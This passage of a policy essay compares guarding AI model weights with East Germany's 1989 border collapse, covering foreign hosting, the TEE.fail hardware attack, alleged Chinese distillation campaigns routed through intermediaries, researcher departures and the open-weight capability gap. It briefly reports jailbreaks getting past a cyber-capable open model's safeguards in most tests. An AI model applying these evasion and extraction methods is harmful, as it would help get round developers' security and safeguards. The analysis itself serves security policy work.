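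Hungary's change of policy was also public and fairly slow. East Germany could read about the fence in May, and Horn warned its government in person ten days before the border opened. A host that wanted to copy weights would have no reason to warn anyone. It could keep its treaty with the United States and go on protecting the building from everyone else while holding a copy that the developer didn't know about.

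### What smuggled chips show about intermediaries

The trade in AI chips is the best evidence of how people in third countries respond to another country's export rules. In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the indictment, they exported 400 Nvidia A100 chips in two shipments, used a Florida company that claimed to be in real estate, and received $3.89 million from China. Investigators stopped two further shipments, half of the total in this case. This can't be used to estimate an interception rate for the whole trade, because prosecutors can count only the schemes they discover.

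Larger companies may also be involved. An indictment unsealed on 8 December 2026 accuses the head of a Chinese electronics company of conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. According to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026), prosecutors say the executive was working on behalf of Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. No court has yet tested these allegations.

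BIS's November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil because BIS thinks the risk of diversion there is unacceptable. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. It probably would not threaten this if every government on the diversion route enforced American rules as strictly as Washington wanted.

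Weights are harder to get hold of than chips, so this evidence needs some care when applied to them. A dealer in Malaysia who buys chips owns them and can resell them simply by breaking a rule about who may buy them. A data centre operator does not own the weights on its machines and usually can't read them without defeating the developer's protections.

Once abroad, weights are much easier to move than chips. A server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, and someone has to pack it, declare it to customs and ship it. An inspector who visits the data centre can see that it is gone. A copy of the weights can cross the border through a cable or in somebody's pocket, and an inspector would still find the chips and the original weights in place. Limits on outgoing data help only if the developer controls the equipment that enforces them, and abroad that equipment is in the host's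 territory too.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, a step the United States no longer controls, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

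Distinguishing between using a model remotely and installing it abroad is sensible if the aim is to protect weights. A customer abroad who queries the model never receives the weights, but a company that installs it in a foreign data centre puts a complete copy within another state's reach. The distinction does not prevent distillation, which requires only the model's answers.

The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until it publishes a final list, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. How restrictive the controls are will depend on which models the final list covers and how readily officials grant licences. Licensing lets the government ask beforehand who will be able to access the weights, but it can't protect them once they are abroad.

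### Ways to keep control of a copy abroad

One remedy is an agreement that the host will not seize or copy the weights. East Germany's experience suggests that a notice period offers little protection, since Hungary owed it six months' notice and gave two days. The host must stand to lose something by breaking its promise. The United States can withhold the next generation of chips, which is a stronger threat than any East Germany could make. But a rival can promise to cover the host's losses, as West Germany did for Hungary. Penalties also won't deter a host that expects to copy the weights undetected.

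The security of the weights depends less on the host's goodwill when the hardware decrypts them only inside the processor. If the developer keeps the keys at home, someone who seizes the building gets only encrypted disks. The developer can also require the machines to request their keys again every hour, so that it can shut down a site soon after relations turn bad. But a broken cable would also shut down the site.

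But this protection is weakest against someone who can take the machines apart. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to read secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors as data passed to and from their memory. With those keys they could also undermine the check developers use to confirm that an Nvidia chip is running in its protected mode. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a thief abroad rarely has but a host state could have for as long as it liked. Cases that erase the keys when opened would make the attack harder, though a state could practise on machines it had bought.

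The only complete remedy is to refuse to host the weights abroad. Foreign customers could still use the model over the network with little loss of speed. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip between Virginia and Jakarta, some 16,000 kilometres apart, takes at least 0.16 seconds. Real cables are longer, which adds some delay, but a model often takes several seconds to write its answer.

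East Germany had a similar option with its allies. It could have banned holidays in Hungary, but travel within the bloc was one of the few freedoms it still offered, and it closed the border with Czechoslovakia only when the exodus was already out of control. A developer can refuse before the first copy of the weights leaves the country. The cause of the 1989 failure is present wherever a host can access readable weights, but a developer that can afford to refuse can avoid it in a way that East Germany could not.

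### The case for hosting abroad

Many developers would lose a lot if they couldn't hold weights abroad. Data centres need a great deal of electricity, and some countries can supply it sooner than the United States can. The law may also require foreign banks, hospitals and government departments to keep their data in their own country. If they can't run an American model there, they can install a Chinese model with published weights on their own machines.

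Foreign hosting may also give the host a reason to protect the weights. Bulgaria guarded its southern border closely because it had its own reasons for wanting it closed. A government that runs public services on a locally hosted model, and doesn't want a hostile neighbour to have it, has a similar interest in preventing theft. A government that can reach the model only through servers in Virginia has less at stake in its security, and after June 2026 it has more reason to look for an alternative.

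A developer could reasonably serve older models from abroad and keep its newest at home. It would lose much less if the host country copied a model that was a year behind, though the copy would still be dangerous if it could help with a cyberattack. The host country will probably ask for the newest model eventually. By then the developer will have buildings, staff and customers there, so refusing will be much harder than it would have been before it sent the first server.

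## Losses that guarding the weights does not prevent

A developer that refuses to send its weights abroad still sends the model's answers there. A competitor that collects enough of those answers can train its own model on them and reproduce some of the original model's abilities without obtaining the weights. East Germany did not have this problem, because a West German hospital could get a Leipzig surgeon's work only if the surgeon came west. Stopping the surgeon at the border therefore prevented the loss.

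### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation usually starts with a model the competitor already has, which can write text and code but is weaker than the model it will learn from. The competitor writes many prompts in an area where its own model does badly, such as fixing bugs, and sends them to the stronger model. It discards the bad answers, for instance by running each piece of code and keeping only what works. It then trains its own model on the remaining answers, adjusting the weights a little at a time until the model gives similar answers by itself.

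Answers that include the reasoning are more useful to competitors than bare results. A pupil who sees the working for a geometry problem may be able to solve the next one, which is hard to do from the answer alone. Competitors therefore try to make the stronger model write out its chain of thought, the intermediate steps before the answer. They can also have it mark their own model's attempts, and train their model to get better marks.

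A weaker model trained on a stronger model's answers is an incomplete copy, because it learns only what the prompts bring out, and its developer still has to pay for the rest of the training. Someone who steals the weights gets every ability at once, including those nobody thought to ask about. If the stronger model refuses to help attack computer networks, the weaker one learns nothing about attacking them from those refusals. But skill at ordinary programming also helps with hacking, and a competitor can copy that skill through harmless prompts.

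Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent distillation. Five billion tokens, at four bytes each, take up 20 gigabytes, a hundredth of the size of a 2-terabyte model. At a million bits a second, copying that model would take about 185 days, but sending the tokens would take less than two if nothing else used the connection. The tokens would also be sent as answers to customers' questions, which the developer wants to let through.

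### What the American agencies alleged

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies have taken billions of tokens in millions of exchanges from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

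American developers restrict access to their models from China, so the companies allegedly used "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that pass on requests and hide their origin. They also went through cloud providers and through resellers that automatically obscure details about the user. To save money, they bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When an American developer blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another.

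That last tactic is displacement, and it is much easier here than it was in Germany. Most of the people East Germany's travel restrictions stopped in 1958 did not switch to the Berlin route, which required a new plan and a risky train journey. A program can switch to another intermediary in seconds, so blocking accounts one at a time probably moves most of the traffic elsewhere without reducing it much.

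The agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately runs at its maximum, and share what they find with cloud companies and resellers. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. An honest customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies say the Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they receive, so they might notice the changes.

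China rejected the accusation the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately comment. According to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state-owned Global Times, the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

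The agencies also call distillation legitimate in itself. They object that the companies got access by deception and against the developers' terms. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that the foreign ministry did not address the allegations against particular companies or the account of how those companies routed their requests. As far as is publicly known, the companies had not addressed them either.

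The agencies' timeline still needs explaining. They say that DeepSeek drew on twelve American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But those two American models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but the period they give would still be too early.

The agencies also infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' work. DeepSeek's technical report for V3 gives 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, and five billion tokens would be about 0.03 per cent of that. A model can learn far more from a well-chosen answer by a better model than from an average web page, so the agencies may be right, but the number of tokens alone doesn't show it.

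The allegation about Moonshot suggests how quickly distillation can work. The agencies say the company used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and by July Moonshot had announced that it would publish K3's weights at the end of the month. If the agencies are right, Moonshot collected the data and trained on it within about seven weeks.

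The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued on the day of the advisory that China could never get ahead in AI because its companies distil American models. That would be true of a company that only distilled, since it would need someone else to stay ahead. But a company can spend the money it saves through distillation on its own research.

### The researcher who changes employer

An AI researcher who moves to another laboratory takes along both labour and knowledge, much as East Germany's emigrating engineers did. RAND calls the most valuable part of this knowledge algorithmic insights, meaning the methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods are two years out of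 date needs eight times as much computing power as a leader to get the same result.

RAND consulted experts, reviewed the literature and looked for gaps in existing protection, and found 44 ways an attacker could get hold of these insights, compared with 38 for weights. Many of these 44 ways don't involve hacking. The experts thought that recruiting people, or exploiting staff mistakes and weak procedures, was highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An employee can also unintentionally give away a method in a conference talk or over dinner.

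This knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a company can't keep it on a few guarded servers. Someone who has worked out that a certain mixture of training data gives much better results can pass that on in a minute, however strictly the company limits outgoing data.

RAND's main remedy is to divide the knowledge into compartments, so that fewer people know a complete method and fewer machines hold it. Suppose 60 researchers all know a six-part training method, and each has a 10 per cent chance of leaving for a rival in a given year. The chance that at least one leaves with the whole method is 99.8 per cent. If instead ten researchers know each part and nobody knows more than one, the chance that rivals can assemble all six parts falls to about 8 per cent.

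Compartments work less well against partial losses. In the same example, there is about a two-in-three chance each year that someone who knows a given part will leave, so rivals learn about four of the six parts in an average year and may be able to work out the rest. Compartments also slow research, because two teams can spend months on the same problem without knowing it, and the person who could have solved it may be on a third team.

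RAND treats weight security as a foundation for protecting a company's methods, partly because someone who has the weights can learn some of the methods from them. A company can protect the two to different levels. If it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights, it might protect those to SL4 and its methods only to SL2. This may be sensible, but the company should then expect some of its methods to get out.

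The law limits what a developer can do about departing staff. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Employees still may not take trade secrets, but these are hard to separate from the experience that makes a researcher worth hiring. East Germany stopped its engineers from leaving by closing the border, and the nearest equivalents for researchers, such as travel limits, raise the same moral objection.

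### How long stolen weights stay valuable

The value of stolen weights depends partly on what anyone can download for free. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the gap between open-weight models, whose weights are public, and the best closed models on sale. He takes an open model's score on an index of many tests and finds the first day a closed model scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

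The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it then grew by a day each day because no better open model came out. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average since January 2026 at about four months.

The gap is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, compared scores on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The best open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored 160, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

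The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own cyber tests, including attacks on simulated company networks. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models were four to seven months behind, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June.

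The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so well-known tests may make open models look closer than they are.

A short gap between closed and open models lowers the value of theft because a thief can wait for an open equivalent. Suppose someone starts copying a 2-terabyte model on the day it goes on sale, over a connection so slow that the theft takes 185 days. If an equally good open model comes out after 93 days, the thief will have copied only half of the stolen one. Even for hacking ability, where the wait is six or seven months, the thief would gain a month at most. A limit on outgoing data therefore only has to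 make theft slower than waiting.

If distillation is one of the reasons open models keep up, a developer that prevents it will probably widen its lead over them, which will make its weights more attractive to steal.

### When strict protection is still worth it

Raschka's dates start when a model goes on sale, and he notes that laboratories may have had equally good private models earlier. If a developer finishes a model three months before releasing it, a thief who takes it the day it is finished has about six months before an open model catches up. That is enough time to use it for research, or to distil it without limits or monitoring.

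Even a short lead can be worth a lot of money. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, argues that many people still pay for the best closed models because these keep making new and more valuable tasks possible while open models catch up on older tasks.

Dangerous abilities are a stronger reason for strict protection, because defenders can use the time that protection gains them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months later Z.AI published GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of the Anthropic researchers' tests. If someone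 had stolen and published Mythos Preview in April, attackers would have had the same abilities as defenders during those five months.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects AI, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become public in April. He made this argument before the flood of serious software flaws that people called "Black October". He expected more attacks, but thought they would speed up an existing trend rather than create a new kind of risk. His evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out.

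Lambert largely stands by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but admits he is nervous about it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

GLM-5.3 is a weak test of what would have happened in April, though. By the time it came out, defenders had spent five months searching for flaws using a model that attackers didn't have. September may have been calm because Mythos was never very dangerous, or because the head start worked. Both sides also have something at stake, since Anthropic sells closed models and Lambert has long argued for open ones.

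### The case for publishing weights

Some developers publish their weights on purpose, and their supporters have good reasons to want more developers to do so. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone. It can also adapt the model to its own work, and the developer can't change the hospital's copy or take it away. Anthropic's customers had no such protection in June 2026, when they lost access to two of its models overnight after a letter from Washington.

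Open models also reach people whom companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on their phones.

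Open models were also cheaper to run in AISI's July tests. One attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The open models did not always get as far, but a small security team or a criminal could afford to run them much more often.

Supporters of open weights argue that defenders benefit at least as much as attackers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

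Safety researchers need weights too. To learn why a model deceives its users, they have to examine its internals, which developers of closed models seldom let outsiders do. AISI depends on open weights for some of its research, even though it warns that users can remove a published model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the copies.

The short gap is probably the best argument against guarding every model as strictly as possible. Isolation, repeated vetting and restrictions on staff are expensive and unpleasant, and for an ordinary model they may help for only a few months, until an equally good one is free to download. This argument is weakest for the first model with a dangerous new ability, because defenders can use those months to prepare. Once an equivalent is public, another copy adds little to what an attacker can already do, so the argument becomes stronger. Anthropic had good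 reason to guard Mythos Preview very closely in April 2026, but considerably less reason by October.
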